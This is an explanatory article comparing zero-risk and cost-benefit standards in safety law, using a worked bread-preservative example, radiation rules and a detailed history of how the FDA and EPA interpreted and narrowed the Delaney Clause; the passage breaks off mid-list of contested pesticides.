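# Zero-risk standards and cost-benefit balancing in safety law

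## How does an absolute safety standard differ from one that weighs costs?

Safety law sets how much protection firms owe the workers, customers and neighbours they put at risk. Some statutes use an absolute standard, which forbids an outcome or a level of risk whatever the benefit of the activity or the cost of compliance. Others use a balancing standard, which sets the required level of safety by weighing the reduction in risk against its cost. Intermediate rules let cost count for some purposes only. One government can use all of these at once. *Legislating Acceptable Cancer Risk from Exposure to Toxic Chemicals* (Rosenthal, Gray and Graham, 1992) described how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) worked under a ban on cancer-causing residues in processed food, health-based limits on toxic air pollutants (until Congress changed that law in 1990), technology-based limits on water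 pollution, and a weighing of risks and benefits for pesticides.

An invented example shows how the results differ. Suppose that bakers add a preservative to sliced bread to keep it free of mould for longer, that 300 million people eat the bread all their lives, and that the preservative causes cancer in laboratory animals. It adds one in a million to the average eater's lifetime risk of cancer. The heaviest eaters take in five times the average dose and face an added risk of five in a million. The preservative therefore causes about 300 extra cancers over a 70-year lifetime, or 4.3 a year, all assumed for simplicity to be fatal. Doing without it would cost $400 million a year in spoilage and new equipment, and would close many small bakeries. Bakers could also use less of it. Halving the dose would cost $15 million a year, cutting it by 80% would cost $60 million, and cutting it by 90% would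 cost $100 million, which is the most the industry could spend without widespread closures.

The simplest absolute standard is an outright ban. If officials find that a bread preservative causes cancer, they must ban it, regardless of how small the risk is or how the ban affects the price of bread. The usual example is the Delaney Clause, the 1958 US ban on carcinogenic food additives. Merrill (1988), a former chief counsel of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the clause, read its text this way in *FDA's Implementation of the Delaney Clause*.

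A health-based standard is a limit that an agency sets by considering only what protects health, not cost. According to *Health-Based Environmental Standards*, an article in the magazine *Resources*, Congress has all but explicitly barred the EPA from balancing costs and benefits when it sets these standards. If the agency decides that nobody should face a risk above one in a million from the preservative, the heaviest eaters exceed the limit and bakers must cut the dose by four-fifths. If it decides that one in 10,000 protects health well enough, the bread already complies. So a health-based law can exclude cost and still be lenient, depending on the risk the agency accepts.

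A feasibility standard requires as much protection as technology and the industry's finances allow, without comparing costs with benefits. Here that means a 90% cut. Driesen (2005), in *Distributing the Costs of Environmental, Health, and Safety Protection*, defined the principle as the most stringent regulation that avoids widespread plant shutdowns, and complained that advocates of cost-benefit analysis treat it as though it ignored cost. Driesen defended it on the basis of how costs and harms are distributed. Spread over 300 million consumers, $100 million a year is 33 cents each, while a cancer seriously harms one person. Widespread plant closures also concentrate serious harm on particular people, and the feasibility standard lets cost limit regulation when it would cause them.

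Under a balancing standard the bakers need only halve the dose, for reasons that the last column of the table begins to explain.

| Kind of law | Required cut in dose | Cost per year | Deaths avoided per year | Money value of those deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing standard | half | $15 million | 2.1 | $30 million |
| Health-based standard (one in a million for the heaviest eaters) | four-fifths | $60 million | 3.4 | $49 million |
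| Feasibility standard | nine-tenths | $100 million | 3.9 | $55 million |
| Outright ban | all | $400 million | 4.3 | $61 million |

The order of the rows depends on the invented numbers. If a cheap substitute were on the market, every law except the health-based one would lead to removal, and that one might too if the agency set a strict enough limit.

Decision theorists call a rule noncompensatory when doing well on other criteria cannot make up for failing one. The ban and the health-based limit are noncompensatory with respect to cost, so a preservative worth $400 billion a year would be treated the same as one worth $400 million. Under a balancing standard, a large enough benefit can justify almost any risk.

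### How a cost-benefit test works

The calculation starts with statistical deaths. Nobody can predict which consumers will fall ill, so analysts multiply the change in each person's risk by the number of people exposed. Halving the dose lowers lifetime risk by one in two million for each of 300 million people, which prevents 150 deaths over 70 years, or about 2.1 a year.

The next step is to put a price on the reduction in risk. The value of a statistical life is the amount that people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death, scaled up to one death. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to escape a one in 100,000 risk of death, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death among them. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives that figure for analyses that use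 2025 as their base year. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and it has grown because prices and incomes have risen.

The figure is based on evidence about behaviour, but officials still have to choose how to apply it. In 2024, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance that valued children's lives at twice the adult rate. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026 and went back to one value for all ages (Federal Register, 2026). A rule on cribs could therefore pass a cost-benefit test under the 2024 guidance and fail under its replacement, even if the danger were the same.

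Analysts then compare each step with the one before it. Halving the dose costs $15 million and provides $30 million in safety benefits, so it passes. Cutting the dose by four-fifths instead of half costs another $45 million and avoids another 1.3 deaths a year, worth $18 million, so the balancing standard requires only the cut by half. The same test can take the form of a cap on spending per case. Rosenthal and colleagues gave the example of a law requiring the EPA to reduce cancer risk until preventing one more case would cost over $5 million. They noted that the White House budget office had often argued for such limits and that environmentalists disputed their legitimacy.

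The last step is discounting, which converts future benefits into present money. A benefit *B* that arrives *t* years from now counts today as *B* / (1 + *r*)^*t*, where *r* is the yearly discount rate. This matters because the bakers pay now to prevent cancers that would take years to appear. If the avoided deaths lie 20 years ahead, a statistical life of $14.2 million counts as $7.9 million at a rate of 3 percent and $3.7 million at 7 percent. The yearly benefit of halving the dose falls from $30 million to $17 million at 3 percent and $8 million at 7 percent. Since halving the dose costs $15 million, the bakers must act at the lower rate but not at the higher one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used 7 percent in July 2026 to state the savings from its proposed revision of radiation rules. Under the other three kinds of law, the discount rate doesn't affect what the bakers must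 do.

### What one in a million means

Individual risk is the added chance of harm to one person. Population risk is the number of cases expected among everyone exposed. A risk too small to change how one person behaves can still cause many cases in a large population. Rosenthal and colleagues put the background chance of cancer in the United States at about one in four, so an added risk of one in a million raises a person's chance from 0.25 to 0.250001. Even 100 such exposures raise it only to 0.2501. Yet a one-in-a-million risk would be expected to cause 300 cancers among 300 million people. Among 2,000 people, the expected number is 0.002, so there would almost certainly be none.

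A statute therefore has to specify whose risk counts. For air pollution, the EPA long used a hypothetical person who lived 200 metres from the source and breathed its fumes outdoors, day and night, for 70 years. Critics objected to basing expensive rules on an exposure that never happens. Supporters answered that highly exposed people have a right to protection however few they are, and that a cautious assumption about exposure helps compensate for ignorance elsewhere in the calculation. David Doniger, a lawyer at the Natural Resources Defense Council, compared this to housing discrimination, where a person gets no less protection for belonging to a small group. His argument supports a cap on individual risk but does not address a tiny risk that reaches everybody, which a regulator who looks at sources one at a time can also miss. In an example from Rosenthal and colleagues, 250 waste sites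 each cause 0.8 cancers a year, which may look acceptable, but together they cause 200 a year.

One in a million is also the usual benchmark for a de minimis risk, meaning one considered too small to regulate. For drug residues in meat, the FDA first used one in 100 million, which it regarded as essentially zero, and moved to one in a million when it adopted a more cautious way of calculating risk. Rosenthal and colleagues cited a survey in which officials, environmentalists and industry leaders could neither trace the number's origin nor offer a principled basis for it. Merrill recounted that US courts have been willing to read an exception for de minimis risks into a statute where regulation would bring "a gain of trivial or no value", unless Congress has been "extraordinarily rigid". Such an exception turns a ban into a very strict numerical limit, which someone then has to choose and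 defend.

### Why zero risk requires a ban

If a poison does no harm below some threshold dose, a limit under that threshold gives complete safety and the product can stay on sale. Regulators generally assume that carcinogens and radiation have no such threshold. In the linear no-threshold model, harm is proportional to dose even at the lowest doses, so added risk = *k* × dose, where *k* measures the strength of the agent. Only a zero dose brings the risk to zero, which for the preservative means a ban. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) makes the general point in *ALARP "at a glance"*, its guide for inspectors, that the risk from an activity never disappears entirely unless the activity stops.

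Choosing the model is partly a policy decision. Laboratories give animals higher doses than people encounter, and several curves can fit the same animal data while their low-dose estimates differ by factors of hundreds or thousands. The EPA's standard method, as Rosenthal and colleagues described it, assumed a straight line at low doses and used a cautious upper estimate of its slope. The agency said that the true risk was probably lower than its figure and might be zero. The 300 cancers in the bread example are likewise a plausible upper limit, so an analyst who treats them as a best guess in a cost-benefit test will overstate the benefit of removal.

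The evidence is better for radiation, though still contested at low doses. Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, reported the NRC's estimate that 100 millirem a year would raise the lifetime risk of dying of cancer from 20 percent to 20.35 percent. If risk rises in proportion to dose, 3 millirem a year would add about one in 10,000 to that lifetime risk. An average American already receives about 620 millirem a year from natural and human-made sources, so no rule for nuclear plants could bring anyone's dose to zero.

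A May 2025 executive order called the linear model flawed and directed the NRC to consider fixed limits instead. The commission considered a "go/no-go" system in which radiation below a set dose would count as categorically safe. It rejected this system for lack of scientific support, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), and kept the linear model as the best available consensus.

### A limit and a duty to go below it

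A firm whose risk is just below a limit has done all that the limit requires. Many safety laws also require the firm to keep reducing the risk for as long as it is reasonable to do so. US radiation rules have worked this way for decades. As McDermott (2026) explained in *As Trump boosts nuclear power*, dose limits set the maximum, and the principle of keeping doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) lowered exposures further.

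The NRC's July 2026 proposal would keep the dose limits but drop ALARA. The public limit would remain 100 millirem a year above background. Between 25 and 100 millirem, operators could use a cost-benefit analysis to decide whether a reduction was worth making. Below 25, they would have no duty to reduce the dose, which is close to a de minimis exception. The proposal would therefore balance costs only below a fixed health limit. The NRC would also allow case-by-case variances from the public dose limits, so even the health limit would have an escape clause.

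Specialists Pappas interviewed disagreed about the loss. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist, said that operators had driven doses as low as possible and that "the 'reasonable' part got lost". Amir Bahadori, a nuclear engineer, doubted that doses would stay so far below 25 millirem without regulatory pressure. Both accept that the open-ended duty has held exposures far below the legal maximum, but they differ over whether the last few millirem of reduction were worth the effort.

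### Who decides, and who has to prove it

With a ban, the legislature makes the value judgement in advance, but the agency keeps some discretion. Merrill pointed out that the FDA still had to decide whether a substance was a "food additive" and whether an animal study showed that it "induced cancer", and evidence on the second point is often equivocal. Under a health-based standard, the legislature names the goal and the agency sets the numerical limit. Under a feasibility standard, the agency studies the available equipment and companies' finances. A balancing standard gives the agency the most discretion, since it must judge both what a risk reduction is worth and what it costs. Courts review all of these decisions, but according to Rosenthal and colleagues, they generally defer to an agency on how to translate vague words into specific rules.

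In Britain, firms do much of the initial weighing of costs against safety. Under the duty to reduce risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), an employer must adopt a safety measure unless it can show that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. How much risk is tolerable remains disputed. In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, a report to the prime minister, Fingleton (2025) argued that the government should define this nationally instead of leaving it to individual regulators.

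The statutory categories are less distinct in practice. Rosenthal and colleagues found no apparent relationship between a statute's wording and how the EPA office administering it used risk estimates. Offices under different mandates had settled on their own customary ranges of acceptable risk, and two offices enforcing the same "unreasonable risk" test calculated risk differently.

The burden of proof can matter as much as the standard. Suppose the evidence on the preservative is too weak to settle whether it causes cancer in anyone. US food law bars approval of an additive unless the data establish that it is safe, so the preservative could not be used in the bread. If the law instead made the agency prove an unreasonable risk, the preservative would stay on the market. Under US pesticide law, as Rosenthal and colleagues described it, a manufacturer had to demonstrate the safety of a new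 pesticide, but the EPA had to prove that an existing one was unreasonably risky. The EPA also carried the burden for industrial chemicals already in use, and in the first 14 years of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 it took 22 actions, covering five substances. Some observers blamed this low number on the vagueness of the balancing test. Others pointed to the agency's fear of being overruled in court, or to a provision that made the Act give way to other environmental laws.

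## What did the Delaney Clause ban, and how did regulators narrow it?

The Food Additives Amendment of 1958 required companies to prove that a new additive was safe before selling it. The Delaney Clause, named after Representative James Delaney of New York, added the rule that "no additive shall be deemed to be safe if it is found to induce ...". The evidence could come from people or animals that had eaten the substance, or from other tests "appropriate" for judging food additives.

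Congress enacted the rule in three versions. The 1958 version covers food additives. A 1960 law applied nearly the same words to colour additives, with one part for colours people swallow and another for colours in products such as hair dye. The third version, for animal drugs and feed additives, has an exception that Congress created in 1962 and carried into a separate clause for animal drugs in 1968. The exception lets farmers give livestock a carcinogenic drug if it does the animals no harm and "no residue" turns up in the meat, milk or eggs.

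Each version of the clause qualifies a general requirement that the substance be safe. Cooper (1985), a former FDA chief counsel, explained in *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* that the agency took "safe" to mean a reasonable certainty of no harm, not zero risk. Officials could therefore approve a low dose of an additive that damaged the liver at high doses, but the clause seemed to rule out any dose of a carcinogen.

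### Why Congress wanted no discretion

Delaney had led a House investigation into chemicals in food. Its 1952 report included evidence from the National Cancer Institute that many chemicals cause cancer in animals. Three years later the FDA allowed residues of a carcinogenic pesticide called Aramite on some crops, up to one part per million, after expert advisers said this amount posed no hazard. Delaney told a hearing that the decision had opened a door to carcinogens in food, and that the door "should be slammed shut and locked".

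Scientists who testified on the 1958 law disagreed about whether a carcinogen could have a safe dose. William Smith of the Sloan-Kettering Institute said nobody could establish one with confidence. Francis Ray of the University of Florida thought some carcinogens might have a safe dose but wanted the law to assume, at least tentatively, that none did. Maurice Seevers of the University of Michigan insisted that every compound had a dose with no effect and that the law should not restrict the people who judged the evidence.

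The FDA's bill had no cancer clause. The agency argued that the general safety test already kept carcinogens out and that the law did not need to single out one disease. Its parent department also warned that Delaney's first draft could ban sugar and olive oil, because injecting them into animals could produce tumours. According to the National Research Council's *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987), the House committee published its report on the bill without the clause on 28 July 1958, and Delaney persuaded it to add one before the floor debate on 13 August. The department supplied the final wording, which limited the ban to substances that caused cancer when eaten or in other "appropriate" tests.

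Merrill could not tell from the record whether Delaney's colleagues thought they had conceded anything. They may have believed the FDA's assurance that the clause changed nothing, or they may have given up some future flexibility to save the bill.

In 1960, Arthur Flemming, the secretary of health, education and welfare, told Congress that nobody knew "how to establish a safe dose of any cancer-producing substance". His scientists would keep full discretion to decide whether a substance caused cancer, but if it did, they had no reliable basis for choosing an amount to allow. If scientists ever found one, he would ask Congress for the authority to use it. Flemming also argued that because people could not avoid some carcinogens, the government had more reason to stop companies from adding others. The rule therefore rested partly on ignorance about dose, and Flemming wanted Congress to decide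 when scientists knew enough to change it.

In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, drew on this history when it refused to exempt trivial risks from the colour clause. The court also pointed to public fear of cancer, which was killing about 250,000 Americans a year by 1960, and to a belief that the country could manage without a few dyes. Delaney had said that colours offered nothing except "eye appeal". Supporters of the food clause also expected to lose little by it. In 1957 Wilhelm Hueper, a National Cancer Institute scientist who favoured a ban, had identified only four direct food additives, eight food colours and three classes of contaminant as likely targets.

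### What counted as an additive

The FDA first had to decide whether a substance was an additive. The law defines a food additive as a substance whose intended use can reasonably be expected to make it part of a food or affect the food's characteristics, but excludes substances that qualified experts generally recognise as safe. For ingredients in use before 1958, experts may rely on people's long experience of eating them instead of scientific studies. The D.C. Circuit noted a possible contradiction, because the FDA might be able to recognise a substance with a trivial cancer risk as safe and so avoid a clause that made no allowance for trivial risks. The court did not resolve it.

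The definition also leaves out any use that the FDA or the Department of Agriculture had approved before 1958. This exemption protected nitrites, which preserve meat and prevent botulism but can help to form potent carcinogens. In 1979 the two agencies were waiting to learn whether a laboratory experiment showed that nitrite itself caused cancer. They asked the attorney general whether they could phase it out if it did. He replied that once they made such a finding, only Congress could allow its continued use. Officials then turned to approvals from before 1958. A court had already accepted that one covered meat, and in 1980 the Department of Agriculture obtained evidence of another that covered poultry. Nitrite was therefore not a "food additive" in either, and the clause did not apply.

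Pesticides on raw crops had a separate exemption. A 1954 law required the FDA to weigh consumers' health against the need for an adequate food supply when it set limits for them. Under a "flow-through" provision in the 1958 law, a residue could pass from the crop into processed food as long as its concentration stayed within the limit for the raw crop. Processed food could therefore lawfully contain a carcinogenic pesticide that a manufacturer could not lawfully have added. The National Research Council suggested two explanations: lawmakers regarded pesticides as necessary and many additives as optional, and the Delaney Clause arrived so late that most of them may not have noticed the conflict.

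The FDA created another exemption itself. In 1974 it claimed the power to limit industrial contaminants such as PCBs as substances "added" to food. Read literally, the law would then also have made PCBs in fish a food additive, because companies that used PCBs could reasonably expect some to reach rivers. This would have made every contaminated fish illegal. The agency avoided this by reasoning that a contaminant with no function in food could not be a food additive. It also kept aflatoxin, a mould product that probably causes liver cancer in people, outside the clause. Merrill pointed out that the FDA never explained why aflatoxin in peanuts did not become an additive when a manufacturer used the peanuts in peanut butter.

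### What counted as a finding

The clause does not specify who decides whether an additive induces cancer, or on what evidence. By tradition, the FDA commissioner decides. That requires judging whether tumours in one sex of one species are enough, whether benign tumours count, and whether a laboratory ran its study properly. Merrill thought the agency had probably been more willing to find cancer in tests of new additives than in tests of familiar ones.

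In 1973 the FDA read the words "induce cancer" narrowly when it considered a request to add selenium to livestock feed. Selenium is an essential nutrient for many animals, but high doses had produced liver tumours in laboratory studies. The FDA concluded that the tumours appeared only in animals whose livers the selenium had already damaged, and that no damage occurred when the diet contained less than 0.5 parts per million. It reasoned that selenium therefore had a safe dose and that the clause did not apply. The agency also expected livestock to excrete any selenium they did not need, so people would eat no more of it than before. Nobody filed a formal objection to the approval, although according to Merrill it was the first time since the clause took effect that the FDA had knowingly allowed an animal carcinogen to be added to food.

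The FDA had to interpret the word "appropriate" when it reviewed lead acetate, the colouring agent in Grecian Formula hair dye. Lead acetate caused cancer when rats and mice ate it, but people put it on their hair. The manufacturer commissioned a radioactive tracer study, which found that about half a microgram of lead entered the body with each application. Cooper noted that a normal person's bloodstream already contains 35 micrograms or more. The FDA estimated that the added lifetime cancer risk was no more than one in a million, and in 1980 it ruled that the feeding studies were not appropriate for judging a hair dye.

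The FDA based its selenium decision on a biological account of how the tumours arose. Its reasoning on lead acetate was weaker. It rejected the feeding studies largely because people absorb only a tiny amount of the chemical, but the amount people absorb does not affect whether a feeding study can show that a chemical causes cancer. Merrill thought the agency had asserted its conclusion more than argued for it. The FDA said that such an unusual combination of facts would rarely, if ever, recur.

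### How better detection made the ban stricter

The clause sets no numerical limit, so its reach depends on what chemists can detect. Until 1955, laboratories usually reported a pesticide residue below 0.05 parts per million as zero. Later methods were more than a thousand times as sensitive. FDA researchers analysed 120 foods between 1980 and 1982 and found 60 chemicals, 39 of them at levels that 1955 methods would probably have missed.

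If a food contains 0.001 parts per million of a carcinogen, a limit of 0.05 parts per million allows it whether or not anyone can measure the residue. Under a ban on any amount, the food appears legal until a laboratory has an instrument sensitive enough to detect the residue. The manufacturer must then remove the carcinogen, even though neither the food nor its danger has changed.

Meanwhile, toxicologists were identifying more carcinogens. The biochemist Bruce Ames reported that the National Cancer Institute had tested about 200 chemicals in eight years and judged 60 percent of them carcinogenic, although it may have chosen chemicals that were already suspect. Ames also argued that ordinary meals contain many natural carcinogens, in far larger amounts than synthetic ones. Other scientists accused him of playing down the danger from synthetic chemicals. The epidemiologists Richard Doll and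 Richard Peto attributed nearly a third of all cancers to diet but no more than 1 percent to chemical additives in food, including pesticides. By the early 1980s, the FDA had reason to doubt lawmakers' assumptions in 1958 that few additives caused cancer and that those few were a serious threat.

### The "no residue" exception

Better detection affected animal drugs most directly. Before 1958 the FDA had approved diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone, to make livestock grow faster, although scientists already knew that it caused cancer in animals. After the clause passed, the agency refused new applications to sell DES, but companies with older approvals could keep selling it. Congress added the "no residue" exception in 1962 so that all the companies could compete on equal terms.

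Under the exception, the FDA chooses the test that determines whether a residue is present. Representative Leonor Sullivan objected that later tests often found residues that earlier ones had missed. The government had recently spent $10 million removing hormone-treated chickens from the market for this reason. The House rejected her proposal to delete the exception.

No test can prove that meat contains none of a drug, only that any residue is too small for the test to detect. The FDA at first asked for the most powerful practical test, but chemists kept inventing better ones, which would have meant constantly revising the terms of approval. By 1970 it generally wanted tests that could measure two parts per billion. That treated strong and weak carcinogens alike, so in 1973 the agency proposed to work backwards from risk. With the one-in-a-million benchmark that it later adopted, the method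 has four steps:

1. From animal studies, officials estimate the daily dose that would give a person a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million.
2. They estimate how much of each food from treated animals people eat.
3. They calculate the concentration in each food that would keep the total below that dose.
4. The drug's maker supplies a test that can reliably detect that concentration.

For example, suppose that 1.5 micrograms of a drug a day carries a risk of one in a million, and that people eat 500 grams of meat a day. The meat may then contain up to three parts per billion of the drug. Under the FDA's eventual regulations, meat with two parts per billion counted as having "no residue".

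The Justice Department rejected that last step. Its Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *The Food and Drug Administration's Discretion to Approve Methods of Detection* (1995) that if an approved test detected any residue, the exception did not apply. But it also said that the FDA could consider risk when choosing a test and did not have to adopt a more sensitive one that became available. In the example, the agency could approve a test that detects three parts per billion but nothing lower, and the meat would pass. The Office of Legal Counsel acknowledged that the practical results might be indistinguishable from those of the approach it rejected.

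DES eventually lost its approvals despite the exception. In 1971 a new test detected residues in beef liver. The FDA lengthened the gap between the last dose and slaughter from two days to seven, but residues still appeared. When researchers implanted radioactively labelled DES in animals, they could detect it 120 days later. The agency withdrew its approvals, a court overturned that decision in 1974, and the FDA withdrew them again in 1979 because no available test was good enough.

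### Packaging and impurities

Small amounts of packaging material pass into food. In 1978 Merrill reported an FDA estimate that as many as 10,000 substances might reach food from packaging, machinery and cleaning products. In 1977, Coca-Cola was about to sell drinks in a plastic bottle made by Monsanto when early results suggested that acrylonitrile, an ingredient of the bottle, caused cancer in rats. Under extreme test conditions, traces of acrylonitrile had passed from Monsanto's first bottle into its contents. A test sensitive to ten parts per billion detected none from a redesigned bottle. The FDA commissioner, Donald Kennedy, reasoned that some must still escape, which made acrylonitrile a food additive, and that nobody had shown it to be safe. He could not consider that plastic bottles cause fewer injuries than glass ones.

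In *Monsanto Company v. Kennedy* (1979), the D.C. Circuit sent the decision on the acrylonitrile bottle back to the FDA commissioner. It said he could decline to treat a substance as an additive if the amount reaching food was "so negligible as to present no public health or safety concerns". This was a de minimis exception to the definition of a food additive, not to the Delaney Clause. The FDA had not used the clause against the bottle, and had deliberately avoided a final judgement on whether acrylonitrile caused cancer because the animal study was unfinished.

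Impurities posed a similar problem, because no manufacturer can make a perfectly pure chemical. During the 1960s and 1970s the FDA generally banned an additive that contained a carcinogenic impurity, even if the additive itself had not caused cancer in tests. It made exceptions for lead and arsenic, which are present in nearly everything. In 1982 it announced a "constituents policy", under which the clause applied only to the additive as a whole. If the additive did not cause cancer in animals, the agency would judge the impurity under the general safety test, asking whether its risk was significant. The FDA immediately approved Green No. 6, a dye for drugs and cosmetics that contained traces of a carcinogen called p-toluidine. The estimated cancer risk was between one in 15 million and one in 150 million.

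The constituents policy has a logical weakness. If a carcinogen has no safe dose, as the FDA still assumed, a dye that contains one must also cause some cancer, even if an animal study of the whole dye may be too small to show it. Glenn Scott challenged the approval of a related dye, Green No. 5, arguing that the clause barred any additive containing a carcinogen. In *Scott v. Food and Drug Administration* (1984), the Sixth Circuit ruled that the FDA had complied with the words of the statute because no test had found that the dye itself induced cancer. That same year, the agency approved Monsanto's bottle under the same policy, treating the plastic as the additive and acrylonitrile as a constituent.

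### Saccharin

None of these arguments worked for saccharin, an artificial sweetener that Americans had used since the early 1900s. On 9 March 1977, the FDA announced that a Canadian government study in rats had confirmed saccharin as a carcinogen, and that the agency must therefore ban it from food (Merrill, 1978, *Regulating Carcinogens in Food*). The FDA had classified saccharin as a food additive a few years earlier. The study linked the cancers to saccharin itself rather than an impurity, and people ate it directly. The estimated cancer risk was about one in 10,000, a hundred times the level the agency treated as insignificant.

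Consumers, food companies and doctors who treated diabetic children protested. Congress barred the FDA for two years from restricting saccharin based on the existing animal evidence. By 1988 it had renewed the moratorium four times. Congress left the clause in force for every other additive.

Some critics accused the FDA of citing the clause to make it look ridiculous, since the general safety requirement would also have justified banning saccharin. The FDA had always read that requirement as barring it from considering an additive's benefits. So repealing the Delaney Clause would not have let officials weigh saccharin's value to diabetics against its risk, which only Congress could do.

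### Avoidance and deterrence

Merrill wrote that administrators who think a law no longer makes sense reduce the number of cases it covers or reinterpret it. The FDA did both, and by his count it relied on the Delaney Clause only four times to keep a substance out of food. Cooper traced how each decision made the next one easier. Work on animal drugs, still unfinished when he wrote, had accustomed the agency to calculating cancer risks, and it then did the same for hair dye and impurities. The agency went from asking whether a carcinogen was present to asking whether the amount was dangerous, a judgement that Flemming had said nobody could make.

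The four refusals may understate the clause's effect, because the ban may have kept companies from proposing carcinogens at all. A company whose additive had caused cancer in animals had little reason to apply for approval, and Merrill found that the FDA rarely received such applications. But he also gave other explanations. Most of the suspect ingredients were in use before 1958, few had been thoroughly tested, and few of those that companies and scientists tested over the next decade appeared to cause cancer. As late as 1984, a National Academy of Sciences committee found no toxicity information for 46 percent of 8,627 chemicals used in food. The general safety requirement would also have discouraged applications for carcinogens, since the FDA said at the time that no carcinogen could meet it. The clause probably deterred some applications, but the shortage alone does not show how many.

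The FDA could have asked Congress for more discretion, as Flemming had promised. In 1981 the GAO, Congress's audit office, used the subtitle of its report *Regulation of Cancer-Causing Food Additives* to ask whether it was time for a change. Several bills to modernise the food safety laws failed. Merrill thought the saccharin affair had persuaded some officials that Congress would exempt a popular product but would not change the clause itself, so any general solution would have to come from the agency. In 1986 the FDA approved two dyes that it admitted caused cancer in animals, because it considered the risk to people trivial. Its earlier decisions had all relied on some word in the statute, but this time it claimed an inherent power to depart from the text. The D.C. Circuit overruled it in 1987.

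## What happened when courts enforced the Delaney Clause to the letter?

The two dyes the FDA approved in 1986, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, coloured cosmetics such as face powder and nail products. Both caused cancer in laboratory animals that ate them. A panel of government scientists estimated that a user's added lifetime risk of cancer was at most one in 19 billion for Orange No. 17 and one in nine million for Red No. 19. If 300 million people used the dyes all their lives, Red No. 19 would cause at most 33 cancers and Orange No. 17 would almost certainly cause none. The FDA called the risks "so trivial as to be effectively no risk" and proposed a de minimis exception for any lifetime risk below one in a million.

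Public Citizen, a consumer group, challenged the approvals. The D.C. Circuit assumed the estimates were accurate and agreed the risks were trivial. A person who ate one peanut with the permitted level of aflatoxin every 250 days would run a greater risk than a user of either dye. The court also recognized that the ban could make cosmetics more dangerous. Because the clause covers only cancer, a manufacturer barred from using a dye with a one-in-20-million cancer risk might switch to a dye with a one-in-10-million risk of some other harm.

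The court nevertheless ruled against the FDA, "with some reluctance". Courts usually presume that an agency may ignore trivial matters, but only if doing so serves the purpose of the statute. The general safety rule required the FDA to consider exposure and other factors, but the Delaney Clause left it no discretion once it found that a dye caused cancer. Congress had also considered and withheld the power the FDA was claiming. In 1960, some scientists asked Congress to let officials approve a minute amount of a carcinogen if experts judged it probably harmless, and the House committee refused because this would weaken the clause.

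After the lawsuits began, the FDA also argued that the words "induce cancer" expressed a regulatory judgement, so a dye that gave laboratory animals tumours might still not "induce cancer" in the legal sense. The court called this the same question "in a new guise". The court left the constituents policy alone because in those cases the FDA had not found that the additive as a whole caused cancer.

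The cosmetics industry warned that an equally strict reading of the food clause would outlaw vitamins C and D, calcium and protein, which animal studies had also linked to cancer. The court replied that it was ruling only on colours, and that Congress would surely act if the law ever threatened essential foods. It also said the time for Congress to grant relief for the dyes "may well have arrived".

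### Why raw and processed food had different rules

The EPA had taken over pesticide limits from the FDA in 1970, so it had the most to gain from a de minimis exception to the food clause. It set limits for raw crops by weighing risk against the need for food, and the flow-through provision let processed food carry residues up to the same limits. Residues above those limits counted as food additives, and the Delaney Clause banned them if the pesticide caused cancer.

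Drying, milling and juicing can all concentrate residues. Suppose that the EPA allows ten parts per million of a carcinogenic pesticide on grapes, that most grapes carry two, and that drying raises this to six. The statute appeared to permit the raisins, because six is below the limit for grapes. But *The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996* (Bauer, 1997) explained that the EPA required a separate approval whenever processing raised the concentration, even if the result stayed below the limit for the raw crop. The Delaney Clause made that approval impossible for a carcinogen. The agency then refused to set a limit for the grapes as well, since growers could not know in advance which grapes would become raisins. Without these limits, it would not register the pesticide for use.

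A carcinogenic pesticide on a crop with no processed form faced only the balancing test. The National Research Council called this contrast the "Delaney Paradox" and found no scientific reason for it. It was concerned that the EPA had let some pesticides with estimated cancer risks as high as one in 10,000 stay in use.

The clause also protected older pesticides from competition. The EPA had used it to reject new products that were weak carcinogens but never to revoke an existing approval, usually because it considered the data inadequate. So farmers kept using products that could be more dangerous than the ones the agency had rejected. The council attributed about 90 percent of the estimated cancer risk from pesticides in food to uses approved before 1978.

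### Comparing zero risk with one in a million

The EPA had identified 53 pesticides that caused or might cause tumours. The council estimated the risks from 28 of them and compared four possible rules:

| Rule | Foods covered | Estimated cancer risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| No risk allowed | All foods | 100% |
| No risk allowed | Processed foods and the crops they come from | 55% |
| Risk up to one in a million | All foods | 98% |
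| Risk up to one in a million | Processed foods and the crops they come from | 35% |

Critics of the clause often compared the 55 percent of estimated risk it would remove with the 98 percent that a uniform one-in-a-million limit would remove. The two rules differ in the foods they cover as well as the risk they allow. If both covered the same foods, the zero-risk rule would always remove more risk. The clause removed less because it didn't cover foods with no processed form, which accounted for 45 percent of the estimated risk.

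The better argument for permitting a small risk was that it would preserve more pesticide approvals with little added risk to health. A zero-risk rule for all foods would have revoked every approval for the 28 pesticides. The one-in-a-million limit would have revoked 32 percent of those approvals and still removed nearly all the risk, because ten pesticides on 15 foods accounted for almost 80 percent of it. According to Bauer, the Delaney Clause would have revoked 51 percent.

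Fungicides accounted for about 60 percent of the estimated risk, and about 90 percent of those in use, by weight, were known or suspected carcinogens. Many were close substitutes, so if the EPA banned one, farmers could switch to another that was just as dangerous or worse. The council calculated that banning fungicides one at a time would sometimes increase the total cancer risk.

These figures are rough. The council assumed that every food carried the maximum legal residue, and its estimates of each pesticide's potency could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. It advised readers to rely on the general pattern instead of the exact numbers. *Delaney Lives! Reports of Delaney's Death Are Greatly Exaggerated* (Turner, 1998), a lawyer's defence of the clause, objected that the council had apparently treated all carcinogenic residues in processed food as illegal. If so, the council overstated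 what the clause cost farmers, because the law banned only residues above the limit for the raw crop.

### Four pesticides in court

In October 1988, the EPA announced that it would allow a carcinogenic residue in processed food if the lifetime risk was below one in a million. It reasoned that the D.C. Circuit had ruled only on colours. The following May, the Natural Resources Defense Council, the state of California, Public Citizen, the AFL-CIO trade union federation and several individuals petitioned it to revoke approvals for carcinogenic pesticides. The agency refused for four of them:

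- benomyl, on raisins and tomato products
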